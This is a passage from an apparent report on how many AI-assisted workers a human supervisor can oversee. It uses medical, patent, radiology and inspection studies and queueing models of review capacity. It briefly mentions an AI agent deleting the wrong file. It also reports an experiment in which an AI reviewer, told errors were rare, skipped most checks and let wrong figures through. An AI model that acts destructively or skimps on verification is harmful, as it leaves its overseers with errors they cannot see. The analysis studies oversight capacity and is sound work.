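Most of the problems occurred at the start of the day, when many rooms received their first patient at about the same time. On at least 96% of days, the number of cases in their critical portion at once peaked by 8 a.m. The critical portion of a first case lasted 22 minutes on average, so if two patients were ready together and no other anesthesiologist was free, the second would wait about that long.

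Staggering the first operations or bringing in more anesthesiologists for the start of the day would therefore remove most of the lapses. But at three rooms per anesthesiologist, lunch breaks would then cause lapses on many days unless the hospital hired relief staff, whose cost would offset the savings from having fewer anesthesiologists.

Scheduling helped so much because the hospital could predict most of the critical moments. Emergencies made up only about 15% of the critical minutes. A supervisor of AI-assisted workers could similarly stagger deadlines so that monthly reports don't all arrive on the same afternoon. Unexpected problems, such as a worker discovering that an AI agent has deleted the wrong file, are harder to spread out.

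The 99% figure is the share of days with at least one lapse anywhere in 24 rooms, so a day with a single five-minute gap counts the same as a day with many. Epstein and Dexter calculated it by replaying the records with hypothetical staffing levels. They did not observe patients who lacked supervision or measure whether any came to harm.

Other anesthesiologists objected to the study in letters to the journal. Cohen, Cohen and colleagues, of the American Society of Anesthesiologists, criticized its methodology. Abouleish and Stead pointed out that in practice a case may wait until the anesthesiologist is free, and that anesthesiologists help one another so that each patient has one at the demanding moments. The study already allowed for such help by assuming that any free anesthesiologist could go to any room. But the point about waiting is a good one, because a supervision lapse in the study's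 calculation may mean a late start rather than an unsupervised patient.

Epstein and Dexter also reported that several colleagues thought an experienced nurse anesthetist could begin or end a simple case without the anesthesiologist in the room. Not counting those periods as critical portions would lower the number of lapses. But two other choices make the study's estimates too low. It left out many lesser alarms that would probably have led to a call for help, and it assumed that anesthesiologists are interchangeable, though some cases need particular skills.

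In an earlier French simulation by Paoletti and Marty, whose predictions Epstein and Dexter were testing, the risk of a lapse with two rooms per anesthesiologist ranged from 14% to 87%, depending on the setting. The risk was higher when operations were short, since patients came and went more often, and lower when there were more rooms, since more anesthesiologists could cover for one another. Having one unassigned anesthesiologist who could go wherever needed greatly reduced the risk.

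The American studies suggest that most clashes do patients no lasting harm. Epstein and Dexter calculated that lapses would occur on nearly every day if each anesthesiologist covered three rooms. Yet in the study by Burns and colleagues, overseeing two or three operations at once instead of one or two added only about two deaths or complications per thousand patients. The comparison is loose because the hospitals and measures differ, but the results make sense if the nurse usually copes, a colleague steps in, or the patient waits. These protections don't help when nobody has noticed the error.

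### Closer supervision of trainee doctors

Finn, Metlay and colleagues (2018), in *Effect of Increased Inpatient Attending Physician Supervision on Medical Errors, Patient Safety*, tested whether closer supervision prevents errors. Their nine-month randomized trial on the general medical wards of a large teaching hospital changed how closely senior doctors supervised residents (doctors in training), not how many residents each senior doctor covered.

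Medical Xpress' *Direct supervision by attendings doesn't reduce medical errors* (2018) describes a crossover trial of two levels of supervision for residents. Under closer supervision, the attending physician, the senior doctor responsible for the patients, joined the residents' work rounds for patients already in the hospital. Under standard supervision, the attending was available but did not join those rounds. The 22 attendings worked under both arrangements, so differences between individual doctors were less likely to distort the result. The analysis covered 1,259 patients.

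The rate of medical errors did not differ significantly between the two arrangements, but a trial with 22 attendings at one hospital could miss a moderate benefit. The result is evidence against a very large reduction in errors from adding a senior doctor to rounds when the residents can already call one.

The closer supervision also had drawbacks. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increased attending supervision may not reduce medical errors* reports that residents spoke less when the attending was there and felt less efficient and autonomous. This could matter for supervision by exception, which depends on junior staff raising their doubts. The attendings rated the quality of care higher when they joined the rounds, but their ratings are weaker evidence than error counts.

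Another teaching hospital, Harbor-UCLA Medical Center in Los Angeles County, did change the ratio. *A Controlled Investigation of Optimal Internal Medicine Ward Team Structure* compared standard ward teams, which had five trainees per attending, to smaller teams, which had two or three. The smaller teams reported better teaching and more time for patients. But deaths, readmissions and length of stay did not differ between the 990 patients treated by the standard teams and the 184 treated by the smaller ones.

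The Harbor-UCLA study was too small to detect an effect like the one in the anesthesia records. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5.06% to 5.75%, researchers would need about 17,000 patients in each group. The study's result is therefore compatible with no effect or with one that would matter to a large hospital system.

A larger study, *Association between surgeon experience, level of supervision, and outcomes after hip fracture* (2026), compared 8,309 supervised hip-fracture operations by residents with 3,056 unsupervised ones. After adjustment for other differences, the death rate in the unsupervised group was 1.01 times the rate in the supervised group (95% confidence interval 0.88 to 1.16), so a 15% increase remains possible even with this many operations. The hospitals presumably let residents operate alone when they were more experienced or the fracture was simple. If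 so, the finding suggests that hospitals chose sensibly when to supervise, but it is weaker evidence about what would happen if they stopped supervising the difficult cases.

### Whether there is a safe maximum

The averages in these studies can hide larger effects on difficult cases. Surgeons, like anesthesiologists, sometimes run overlapping operations. Harvard Gazette's *With two major exceptions, overlapping surgeries are safe overall* (2019) reports that, in a comparison of more than 60,000 operations, overlap did not increase deaths or complications overall. However, patients at high risk because of their age or existing illnesses did worse when operations overlapped, as did patients having coronary artery bypass surgery. A company that enlarged its teams and measured only the average error rate could miss the same pattern if supervisors still caught the obvious mistakes but no longer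 had time for the difficult files.

In intensive care, the number of patients per doctor is less consistently linked to harm. Earlier studies had mixed results, and many used a unit's average caseload over a patient's whole stay, which hides the busiest days. They also overlooked doctors who covered more than one unit. Kahn and colleagues (2023) corrected for both problems and found no link between a doctor's caseload and patients' deaths, according to a summary by Tran. Nurses and other specialists in intensive care may catch problems that a busy doctor misses.

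The number also depends on who is being supervised. *Emergency Physician Assessment of Productivity and Supervision Practices* (2025) surveyed US emergency doctors, who thought they could safely supervise a larger number of residents than of non-physician practitioners. They were also more likely to consider their department's arrangements safe when a larger share of patients was seen under direct supervision. These are opinions, not outcomes, but they match what the referral model would predict.

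The anesthesia records show most clearly how harm changes with the ratio. The rate of death or complications rose by 0.19 percentage points between the lowest and middle groups in the table, and by another 0.50 points between the middle and highest groups. 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality* gives the odds ratio for the second step as 1.10, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.16. The larger second increase suggests that each extra operation does more harm than the one before, but the interval for the first step, 1.01 to 1.08, overlaps with the interval for the second, so a steady rise is also plausible.

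Neither pattern shows a threshold below which adding work is harmless and above which care gets sharply worse, and three broad groups would be too few to locate one. The jump from 35% to 99% of days in the Philadelphia records looks more like a threshold, but it depends largely on every room starting at once. Excluding early-morning cases and staff breaks, the same change in the ratio raised the figure only from 0% to 14%.

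The best evidence on harm also covers at most four operations per anesthesiologist. In the hypothetical office, a supervisor with four workers would have seven and a half minutes for each item, more than enough for a proper check. The anesthesia studies provide no basis for predicting how many more errors a supervisor would miss with a team of 12, about the US average.

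## How the share of errors caught falls with time per item

A supervisor who takes on more workers without more review time has fewer minutes for each item. The number of extra errors missed depends on how quickly a person finds them. A simple curve gives a first estimate, and studies of patent examiners, radiologists, programmers and food inspectors help show how reliable it is.

### The catch-rate curve

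Suppose a supervisor is reading an item that contains one error, and each minute offers the same chance of finding it if it hasn't been found already. If the supervisor finds a quarter of such errors in the first minute, they find a quarter of the remaining three-quarters in the second, and so on. Each minute adds less than the one before because fewer errors are left to find.

Some errors would escape even unlimited reading. Allowing for those, the catch rate after *t* minutes is

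*d*(*t*) = *d*ₘₐₓ(1 − e^(−*kt*)),

where *d*ₘₐₓ is the share of errors that unlimited reading would catch and *k* is the speed at which the supervisor finds them. (This *k* has nothing to do with the number of items each worker submits.)

The formula follows from one in Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, a mathematical model of workplaces that use AI drafts. They start from the chance that a draft still contains an undetected error after *r* hours of review:

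*p*(*r*) = *p*∞ + (*p*₀ − *p*∞)e^(−κ*r*).

Here *p*₀ is the error rate before review, *p*∞ is the rate that would remain after endless review, and κ is what they call the reviewer's verification skill. The share of errors caught is 1 − *p*(*r*)/*p*₀, which works out as

(1 − *p*∞/*p*₀)(1 − e^(−κ*r*)).

So *d*ₘₐₓ is 1 − *p*∞/*p*₀, and *k* is κ, converted from hours to minutes.

Bartolucci and Vivo chose this form because it fits their assumptions that review reduces errors, each extra hour helps less than the last, and review alone cannot remove every error. They did not estimate it from data. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) traces the exponential shape to B. O. Koopman's 1946 US Navy report on search, which describes a searcher who looks steadily but has no idea where the target is. An experienced supervisor usually has some idea where to look, so the curve can only be approximate.

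For the hypothetical office, let *d*ₘₐₓ be 0.9 and *k* be 0.3 per minute, both invented values. If 5% of items are flawed before review, a *d*ₘₐₓ of 0.9 leaves 0.5% flawed however long the supervisor reads. With a *k* of 0.3, the supervisor finds about 26% of the remaining catchable errors each minute. The first minute raises the catch rate by 23 percentage points, the second by 17 and the sixth by only 5.

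The supervisor cannot see the errors beyond *d*ₘₐₓ in the material at hand. For example, a letter may quote a claimant's income exactly as it appears in an out-of-date file. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, the billing code passed its supplied test but ignored refunds. More time with the same material helps little when the supervisor needs a different document or a new test. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that a reviewer's capacity depends on the available evidence as well as on workload.

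### Errors caught and errors missed

As before, the supervisor in the hypothetical office has 360 minutes a day for review, each worker submits 12 items and 5% of the items are flawed. If the supervisor divides the time evenly, the curve gives these results:

| Workers | Minutes per item | Flawed items a day | Catch rate | Caught a day | Missed a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 75% | 2.3 | 0.7 |
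| 10 | 3 | 6 | 53% | 3.2 | 2.8 |
| 20 | 1.5 | 12 | 33% | 3.9 | 8.1 |
| 40 | 0.75 | 24 | 18% | 4.4 | 19.6 |

Going from 10 workers to 20 adds six flawed items a day. The supervisor catches less than one more a day and misses the other five or so.

The 20-worker team produces four times as much as the five-worker team but lets through 11 times as many errors, so higher output explains only part of the increase. The share of outgoing items with a flaw rises from 1.2% to 3.4%. With no review, it would be 5%.

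The number of errors caught approaches a ceiling of about 4.9 a day as the team grows. When the time per item is very short, the curve is almost a straight line, so the catch rate is close to *d*ₘₐₓ × *k* × *t*. The supervisor then catches 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0135 errors per minute of reading, or 4.86 in 360 minutes, and adding workers only changes which items those minutes are spent on.

If the team grows from 5 workers to 20, corrections therefore rise by almost three-quarters even though the catch rate falls by more than half. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on governing AI output where mistakes have serious consequences, generalizes this. For *V* items with an error rate *p* and a catch rate *d*, an institution sees and responds to the *Vpd* errors that reviewers catch. It learns of the other *Vp*(1 − *d*) only if they cause trouble later or someone rechecks the work.

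Whether diminishing returns justify shorter reviews depends on how long an escaped error takes to fix. With 20 workers, spending an extra minute on every item would take a little over two hours of reading for each additional error caught. With five workers, whose items already get 6 minutes each, it would take almost nine hours. In Lijo's example, an escaped error takes ten hours to fix. The extra minute would then be worthwhile for both teams, assuming the supervisor's time is worth no more than that of whoever fixes the error.

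A tool that speeds up checking can compensate for a larger team. If *k* doubled to 0.6, a supervisor of ten workers would catch 75% of errors, the same share as a supervisor of five does now. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested such a tool on people checking whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. People who used the AI assistant spent over 25% less time on each requirement, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points. This is good evidence that less time need not mean worse checking. It is less clear how many more errors the assistant would help a supervisor catch, because most of the improvement was in precision, or how often a positive finding was right, rather than in the share of true positives that people found.

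### Patent examiners with half the time

The largest study of review time, Frakes and Wasserman's *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (2017), followed about 9,000 US Patent Office examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. A promotion to the next pay grade typically cuts the hours an examiner has for each application by 10 to 15%. Examiners at the top grade in the study have about half as long as those at the bottom. For an application on artificial intelligence, the allowance falls from 45.1 hours to 23.4.

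An examiner must grant an application unless they can give a valid reason to refuse it, so running out of time leads to approvals. A supervisor who has found nothing wrong with a letter and needs to clear the queue is in much the same position.

Examiners approved more applications as their time shrank. At the top grade, their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher than it had been at the bottom grade, or 10.3 points higher after a separate adjustment for years of experience. Refusals for obviousness, which are slow because the examiner often has to piece together several earlier documents, fell by about 5 points as a share of all rejections. Examiners also contributed a smaller share of the earlier documents cited in the patents they granted, a rough sign that they searched less.

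The additional patents seem to have been worse than average. Frakes and Wasserman looked at about 172,000 US patents whose owners had also applied in Europe and Japan, where patent offices spend more on each application. The share of these inventions approved by both foreign offices was 7 percentage points lower when the American examiner was at the top grade rather than the bottom.

The study's design makes a causal effect likely, although it was not a randomized experiment. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical group, and Frakes and Wasserman compared each examiner to the same person at other grades. Grant rates jumped at promotions and eventually drifted down again within a grade. If experience simply made examiners more lenient, rates would have risen within a grade instead. Rates also did not jump after pay rises within a grade, which did not cut examiners'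 time. The last two promotions gave examiners more authority to sign off on their own decisions, but grant rates had already risen at earlier promotions that did not add this authority. Supervisors may have informally relaxed their checks at those earlier stages too, so time pressure may not explain the whole increase.

We can compare these results to the curve, though only loosely. Because the curve flattens, halving the time per item can never lose more than half of the catches. In the hypothetical office, going from 6 minutes to 3 loses 29% of them. Frakes and Wasserman estimate that the Patent Office's grant rate would be about 14 points lower if every examiner had as much time as those at the lowest grade, so the office would refuse about 46% of applications instead of 32%. If the grant rate rises by 18.6 points from that lower level, the office loses about 40% of its refusals. That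 is within the limit of one half, but some of those refusals may have been mistaken, and nobody knows how many applications were truly invalid.

Hurried examiners seem to err mostly by granting patents they should have refused. According to Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, applicants were no more likely to appeal against refusals by time-pressed examiners. It also describes an estimate that extra examination effort would cost $660 million a year but save more than $900 million in the costs of obtaining and litigating patents.

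### Radiologists told to read faster

Experiments that directly control how long radiologists spend reading scans have been small. In a pilot at a teaching hospital, five radiologists each read 12 CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis at their normal speed and 12 others of similar difficulty twice as fast. The researchers assigned the scans at random. The radiologists made major misses in 6 of 60 reports at normal speed and 16 of 60 at double speed.

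Because the speeds were randomly assigned, this is direct evidence that hurrying causes mistakes. A simple 95% confidence interval for the increase runs from about 3 to 30 percentage points, but it is probably too narrow because it treats the 120 reports as independent when only five people wrote them. Four of the five did worse at the higher speed. The counts don't include the number of scans that had something important to find, which is needed to calculate a catch rate.

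In an earlier experiment, 14 radiologists read 90 images in three batches, each at a different speed. Nearly all coped with half their usual time, although they said they could not have kept up that pace. They raised fewer false alarms when rushed, possibly because hurried readers report less of everything, real or not. A supervisor's falling rejection rate could likewise come from haste rather than better drafts.

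According to Radiology Business' *Do faster radiologists make more mistakes?*, Leonard Berlin and a colleague, Muroff, have objected that many articles on speed and accuracy are based on a few radiologists reading a few scans. Both experiments are open to that criticism.

Hospital records provide more cases but less control. *Computed tomographic colonography* examined 4,862 scans of the colon for polyps, growths that can become cancerous. Radiologists who spent longer on scans they judged normal found slightly more polyps in other scans, and a 16% increase in reading time was associated with a 1% increase in detection. The average normal scan took 30.5 minutes, which may have been long enough that extra time added little. However, the study compared different radiologists, and the slower ones may have differed in skill or training.

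Two other observational studies show how hard it is to learn about time pressure from records. AuntMinnieEurope's *Does reporting speed matter when it comes to errors?* describes a comparison in which 27 CT scans with errors took an average of 25.8 minutes to report, and scans without errors took 25.0. Neither this difference nor the one for 30 X-rays was statistically significant, but samples this small could easily miss a real effect. Yee's *Neuroradiology exam reading errors slow workflow, boost shift volume* reports that errors in scans such as brain MRIs were associated with busier shifts and longer reading times.

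Yee attributes the longer readings to the errors, but difficult scans could explain both, since they take longer to read and are easier to get wrong. Similarly, if the letters that took longest to check in an office also contained the most missed errors, a manager might conclude that careful reading doesn't help, when those letters may have been harder to check.

### Lines of code per hour

One analysis of software reviews used records from the Personal Software Process, a training method in which developers log their own mistakes and review their own work. Slower reviews removed a larger share of defects, even after allowing for differences in the developers' ability. At the recommended speed of 200 lines of code an hour or less, reviewers found nearly two-thirds of the defects in designs and more than half of those in code. The analysis was observational, so the slower reviews may still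 have differed in other ways.

In *Quality Is Free, Personal Reviews Improve Software Quality at No Cost* (2016), also based on these courses, design reviews caught 53% of the defects that developers introduced while designing their programs. So a person can miss a third to a half of the defects even without a supervisor's workload. It is unclear from these figures whether the reviewers would have caught the rest with more time or whether reading could never have exposed them.

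A company that sells code-review software published what it called the largest case study of code review. In its data, when reviewers went faster than 450 lines an hour, they found fewer defects per line than average in 87% of cases. CMCrossroads' *largest case study code reviews ever* recommends staying below 500 lines an hour and reviewing 200 lines at a time, or 400 at most. This is weaker evidence than the Personal Software Process data, because we can't tell from defects found per line how many defects were there, and reviewers may go faster through code with few defects.

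Both speeds are slow compared to how fast AI agents write. By the estimate that Long and colleagues cite, a reviewer reading 200 lines an hour would need 42 to 60 minutes to check what an agent writes in one minute.

Reviewers may already be giving each code change less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) analyzed code changes in public AI projects run by 224 organizations. Human reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. The rate also fell for changes with no sign of AI use. Less careful reading could explain the decline, but so could cleaner code or automated reviewers that had already made the routine remarks. The study measured comments rather than missed defects, so it cannot show how much the catch rate changed.

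### AI reviewers with a limited number of checks

*Counting the Bandages*, published in October 2026, comes closest to measuring the curve, but its reviewer was an AI model. Lijo gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 short briefs with nine financial figures about three companies, and planted one wrong figure in each brief. To test how detection depends on effort, he limited how many lines the model could look up in the companies' official filings, and used 25 briefs for each limit. Nine lookups covered every line.

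With an exponential curve, the average time to find an error is 1/*k*. Lijo estimated that average at 3.1 lookups, which gives the predictions in the last column.

| Lookups allowed | Planted errors caught | Predicted by the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 32% | 28% |
| 3 | 48% | 62% |
| 9 | 100% | 95% |

The exponential curve fitted only slightly better than a straight line from zero, and it was 14 points too high at three lookups. With 25 drafts per limit, chance could explain that gap.

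The first lookup caught 32% of the errors, about twice as many as a random lookup would have, so the reviewer had some idea which figure looked suspicious. After that, each lookup added about 8 or 9 percentage points, with no sign of diminishing returns. That makes sense for a short checklist, because a reviewer who has checked three of nine figures knows which six remain, whereas someone rereading a long letter may miss the same mistake twice. A supervisor who compares figures to a source might therefore have a straighter curve than one who judges whether an argument is sound.

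In another part of the experiment, 30% of the drafts contained an error. When the reviewer knew this, it let no wrong figures through. When it was told that the rate was only 3%, it made no lookups on 29 of 40 drafts, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs. Across all versions of this test, the reviewer corrected the error whenever it looked up a line that exposed it, so wrong figures got through only where it had not done so.

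These results can't be used to estimate how many errors a person would catch in three minutes. Lookups don't convert directly into minutes of reading, and the AI reviewer did each brief in a separate session, so it could not get tired or bored over the day. The instructions also specified how much weight to give lookups and escaped errors, and the reviewer largely followed them. Every planted error was visible in the filings, so the maximum catch rate was 100%, unlike in most real work. Lijo writes that the experiment "says nothing directly about people". It does suggest a similar test in which human supervisors check such drafts after hearing different accounts of how reliable the team is.

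### Start-up time, expert recognition and skipped items

The basic curve assumes that a supervisor can start finding errors at once, but they may first have to open the file, recall the case and work out what the letter is meant to achieve. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), which builds a theory from programmers' own accounts, found complaints that reviewers have to reconstruct what AI-generated code is meant to do before they can check whether it does it.

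If the first *s* minutes go on this preparation, the catch rate is zero until *s* and then

*d*(*t*) = *d*ₘₐₓ(1 − e^(−*k*(*t* − *s*))).

Some errors have the opposite effect. An experienced radiologist sees a badly displaced fracture immediately but has to search for a small growth in the lung. Similarly, an experienced supervisor might notice at once that a letter cites the wrong benefit. If a supervisor recognizes a share *g* of the errors at a glance and has to search for the others, the catch rate is

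*d*(*t*) = *g* + (*d*ₘₐₓ − *g*)(1 − e^(−*kt*)).

The table compares the basic curve to one with a minute of preparation and one in which the supervisor recognizes 30% of errors at a glance. The other assumptions are unchanged.

| Curve | Catch rate, 5 workers | 10 workers | 20 workers | Missed a day, 20 workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 75% | 53% | 33% | 8.1 |
| One minute of preparation | 70% | 41% | 13% | 10.5 |
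| 30% recognized at a glance | 80% | 66% | 52% | 5.8 |

The three curves differ by ten percentage points with five workers, but with 20 the best catch rate is four times the worst. Studying supervisors who have plenty of time would therefore reveal little about what happens when they are rushed.

If each item needs a minute of preparation, the number of errors caught rises from 2.1 a day with five workers to 2.4 with ten, then drops to 1.5 with 20. At 30 workers, each item would get exactly one minute, all of it spent on preparation, and the supervisor would catch no errors.

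Large teams look safer when supervisors can spot errors at a glance, but the errors they still miss are the ones that take work to find. Spotting errors this way may also be less useful with AI drafts. The programmers reported that polished AI code was harder to review, perhaps because reviewers can no longer tell from clumsy writing that an author did not understand the task.

Errors that aren't obvious at a glance also differ in how long they take to find. The supervisor would find the easy ones quickly and the rest slowly, so a single value of *k* estimated from the first few minutes would overstate how effective longer reviews are.

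The assumption that supervisors divide their time evenly may also fail. A supervisor with 240 items might read some properly and approve the others unread. Bartolucci and Vivo predict that reviewers will let more low-risk drafts through unchecked as their queue grows. The average would still be 1.5 minutes per item (360 minutes divided by 240 items), the same as for a supervisor who skims everything, so we can't tell the two apart from the average.

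If all items look equally risky, whether it is better to skim them all or read fewer of them carefully depends on the curve. Under the basic curve, a supervisor who skims all 240 items catches 3.9 errors a day, and one who reads 60 of them for 6 minutes each catches 2.3. But if every item needs a minute of preparation, the supervisor catches 1.5 errors a day by skimming everything and 2.4 by reading half the items for 3 minutes each.

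### Fatigue during the day

The curve is also based on the assumption that a minute of reading catches as many errors at 4 p.m. as at 9 a.m. Ibanez and Toffel (2017), in *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment*, tested a similar assumption with 12,017 food-safety inspections by 86 inspectors in Alaska and two counties in Illinois and New Jersey. Inspectors cited 3.15% fewer violations with each successive inspection in a day. At that rate, they would cite about 12% fewer violations in the fifth inspection than in the first. They also cited 5.07% fewer violations when a visit was likely to keep them past their usual finishing time. The news site The Counter reported that inspectors might cite 9.9% more violations without these two effects.

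The study did not randomize inspectors' schedules, so it is weaker evidence than an experiment. But Ibanez and Toffel compared the same inspector at the same establishment on different occasions, which rules out that the restaurants visited later in the day were simply cleaner. They also found no sign that inspectors saved easier visits for the end of the day. The evidence on fatigue is fairly strong for an observational study. The result on finishing times is less secure because it lost statistical significance after a finer adjustment for the hour of the day.

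The researchers did not know how many violations each kitchen had. They assumed that inspectors miss violations but do not invent them, and the inspectors they interviewed confirmed this. If so, 12% fewer citations means a 12% lower catch rate. That is less than the 29% loss from halving the review time in the hypothetical office, but a supervisor with a larger team could suffer both.

Inspectors also cited 1.51% more violations at an establishment for each additional violation at the one they had inspected just before. *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, the later journal version, reports the same tendency. Similarly, a supervisor might read less critically after several good letters, even if a different worker wrote the next one.

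Tired readers may also speed up. AuntMinnieEurope's *radiology interpretation performance may slip late in sessions* describes an analysis of several reading experiments. In the four that recorded time, radiologists spent 9% to 23% less on each case as the session went on. In the three with the longest sessions, they also found fewer abnormalities or raised fewer false alarms. The researchers cautioned that the participants may have been adapting to the experiments, which contained unusually many abnormal scans. But if supervisors behave the same way, they will spend less than their average time on items that arrive late in the day and be less likely to notice errors in them.

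## Backlogs when the supervisor is close to full capacity

The catch-rate curve describes a supervisor who spends all 360 review minutes in the day reading. A supervisor this busy will build up a queue, because workers submit items unevenly and some items take far longer to check than others. If nothing arrives between 9:00 and 9:20, the supervisor can't save those 20 minutes for the afternoon, when eight items may arrive together.

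### How long an item waits

For one reviewer who takes items in order of arrival, a standard result from queueing theory gives the average wait before review begins:

*W* = [*u*/(1 − *u*)] × [(1 + *c*²)/2] × *m*.

Here *u* is utilization and *m* is the average time to review an item. The relative variability of review times, *c*, is their standard deviation divided by *m*. It is 0 if every item takes equally long, and about 1 if most letters take a few minutes and an occasional one takes twenty.

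We can derive the formula by adding up the work ahead of a newly arrived item. The supervisor is busy with another item a share *u* of the time. The rest of that review takes *m*(1 + *c*²)/2 on average, which is more than half of *m* when review times vary, because a new item is more likely to arrive during a long review than a short one. The supervisor then clears the queue, which holds *uW* minutes of work on average. So *W* = *u* × *m*(1 + *c*²)/2 + *uW*, and solving for *W* gives the formula.

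In the hypothetical office, let a proper check take 6 minutes on average, with *c* equal to 1.

| Items a day | Utilization | Average wait | Average number of items waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 80% | 24 minutes | 3 |
| 54 | 90% | 54 minutes | 8 |
| 57 | 95% | 114 minutes | 18 |
| 60 | 100% | No stable level | No stable level |

Going from 48 items a day to 57 adds 19% more work and makes the average wait almost five times as long. Five workers produce 60 items a day, the most this supervisor could read if work arrived perfectly evenly. With ordinary variation, the backlog tends to grow at that load because the supervisor can't make up time lost in quiet spells. With six workers, it grows by about 12 items a day, reaching a full day's reading after a five-day week.

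A supervisor who wants to keep the average wait under half an hour can therefore cover four workers if checks average 6 minutes an item. To cover five, the supervisor would have to cut the average check to 5 minutes. The average wait would then be 25 minutes, but the share of errors caught would fall from 75% to 70%, based on the catch-rate curve.

The formula assumes that items arrive at random around a steady average rate. With such arrivals, the wait at 48 items a day falls from 24 minutes to 12 if every check takes exactly 6 minutes. For work that arrives in bursts, Bartolucci and Vivo give an approximation that replaces the 1 in (1 + *c*²)/2 with the squared relative variability of the gaps between arrivals. If the standard deviation of those gaps is twice their average, the wait rises from 24 minutes to 60. Staggering deadlines therefore shortens the queue as well as reducing clashes.

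These are long-run averages, and a queue close to full utilization can take weeks to settle at them. They count only review time, so they leave out the overnight wait for any item still in the queue at the end of the day.

### Why a busy reviewer checks fewer drafts

Supervisors can skip drafts they judge not worth checking instead of letting the queue grow. Bartolucci and Vivo show when this would be rational.

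Suppose a reviewer glances at an AI draft and judges that it has a probability π of containing an error. An escaped error would cost *K*. An hour of review costs θ, because everything else in the queue has to wait. If the reviewer spends *r* hours on the draft, the expected total cost is

θ*r* + *K*π*e*^(−κ*r*),

where κ is again the reviewer's verification skill. At the start, reading reduces the expected loss at a rate of κ*K*π an hour. The reviewer should begin only if that is more than θ, which means only if

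π > θ/(κ*K*).

Above this threshold, the best review time is (1/κ) × ln(κKπ/θ), which rises slowly with the risk. As the queue gets busier, each hour of review delays more items, so θ goes up. This raises the threshold and shortens the reviews of drafts that still get one.

In one of the paper's numerical examples, the number of drafts stays the same but risky ones become more common. The additional review and rework congest the queue, and the error probability above which a draft gets reviewed rises from about 11% to 33%. By the paper's formula, a draft with a 30% chance of error would get 31 minutes of review before the change and none after it. For a draft with a 50% chance of error, review time would fall from 46 minutes to 13.

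This rule minimizes the combined harm from delay and errors only if the reviewer judges the risks well and knows how much harm an escaped error does. A supervisor who hears complaints about every late letter but seldom learns of escaped errors may underestimate *K* and skip too many drafts. The reviewer in the model also relies on warning signs, such as vague citations or missing calculations, that a polished draft may not show.

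### Shorter tasks and longer waits

The waiting-time formula depends on both the average review time and how much review times vary. Bartolucci and Vivo use this to show how AI can save time on the average task and still lengthen the queue.

In one example, a task takes a person one hour without AI, with little variation. With AI, the person spends half an hour reviewing a draft, but in 15% of cases misses an error that later takes the same team an average of 2 hours and 20 minutes to fix. Including that rework, the average task takes 51 minutes instead of 60, but *c*² rises from 0.1 to 1.25 because a few tasks take so long, and everything queued behind them has to wait.

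Their formula gives these average waits:

| Utilization without AI | Wait without AI | Wait with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33 minutes | 42 minutes |
| 76% | 1 hour 45 minutes | 1 hour 45 minutes |
| 90% | 4 hours 57 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

Near full capacity, saving nine minutes on the average task cuts utilization from 90% to about 77%, which shortens the queue more than the extra variability from occasional long repairs lengthens it. When a team has spare time, the same saving shortens the queue only slightly, and the long repairs lengthen it by more.

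In this example, AI lengthens waits only where they are already fairly short, and even there the time from arrival to completion barely changes. At 50% utilization it averages about 93 minutes with or without AI, because the time saved on the task offsets the longer wait. A workplace with rarer but much longer repairs would do worse. The numbers are illustrative, and Bartolucci and Vivo leave estimating them from workplace records to future work.

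### When AI relieves an overloaded team

A team that already has more work than it can handle needs to reduce the total attention that the work takes. In Bartolucci and Vivo's model, AI does this only if

review time + (chance of an escaped error × average repair time) < time per task without AI.

The condition does not depend on how fast the AI writes. It also shows why cutting review time may not help, since shorter reviews miss more errors, which come back as repairs.

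AI reduces a supervisor's workload only if an AI-drafted item takes less attention, on average, than an item written without AI. Suppose six workers in the hypothetical office submit 72 items a day, and each item written without AI takes 6 minutes of the supervisor's time. That adds up to 432 minutes, 72 more than the supervisor has. If an AI-drafted item takes 3 minutes to review, and 2% of these items come back and need 50 minutes each, the returns add an average of 1 minute per item, for a total of 4. The supervisor can then keep up if workers use AI for more than half of the items. If each returned item needed 150 minutes instead, the average would be 6 minutes per item, and using AI would not reduce the workload.

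The model holds the number of incoming tasks fixed, but AI-assisted workers usually submit more. At 4 minutes an item, the supervisor can handle at most 90 items a day, so a 25% increase in output would use up all the spare capacity. If output doubled to 144 items, the supervisor would need 576 minutes.

The calculation also depends on counting all the repairs. If another department or the claimant deals with the escaped errors, the supervisor's queue may shrink while the total work grows. In the model, the whole team's attention is one pool, but Bartolucci and Vivo acknowledge that AI may save junior staff time while overloading the few senior people who can judge the result.

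### Short bursts and sustained overload

The waiting-time formula treats the time needed for each item as independent of the queue. Kc and Terwiesch (2009), in *The Impact of Work Load on Service Time and Patient Safety*, tested that assumption at a US teaching hospital and found that people work faster when busy, but slow down if the pressure lasts.

The first analysis covered about 17,000 trips by patient transporters, who move patients between parts of the hospital. When the share of transporters who were busy rose by 20%, trips took about 3% less time. Transporters have to deliver the patient whatever the workload, so they seem to have worked faster rather than skipped work. But the hospital did not record mistakes, such as taking a patient to the wrong place. After four hours of unusually heavy load, trips became slower.

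Kc and Terwiesch also followed 2,740 heart and chest surgery patients, who stayed an average of 13 days. A 10% increase in the unit's occupancy shortened stays by about 20% when the preceding week's load was held constant, and by about 6% when it was not. When occupancy had been one percentage point above normal for the past week, stays were about 2%, or six hours, longer. By these estimates, a week of occupancy ten points above average would lengthen stays enough to cancel most of the reduction.

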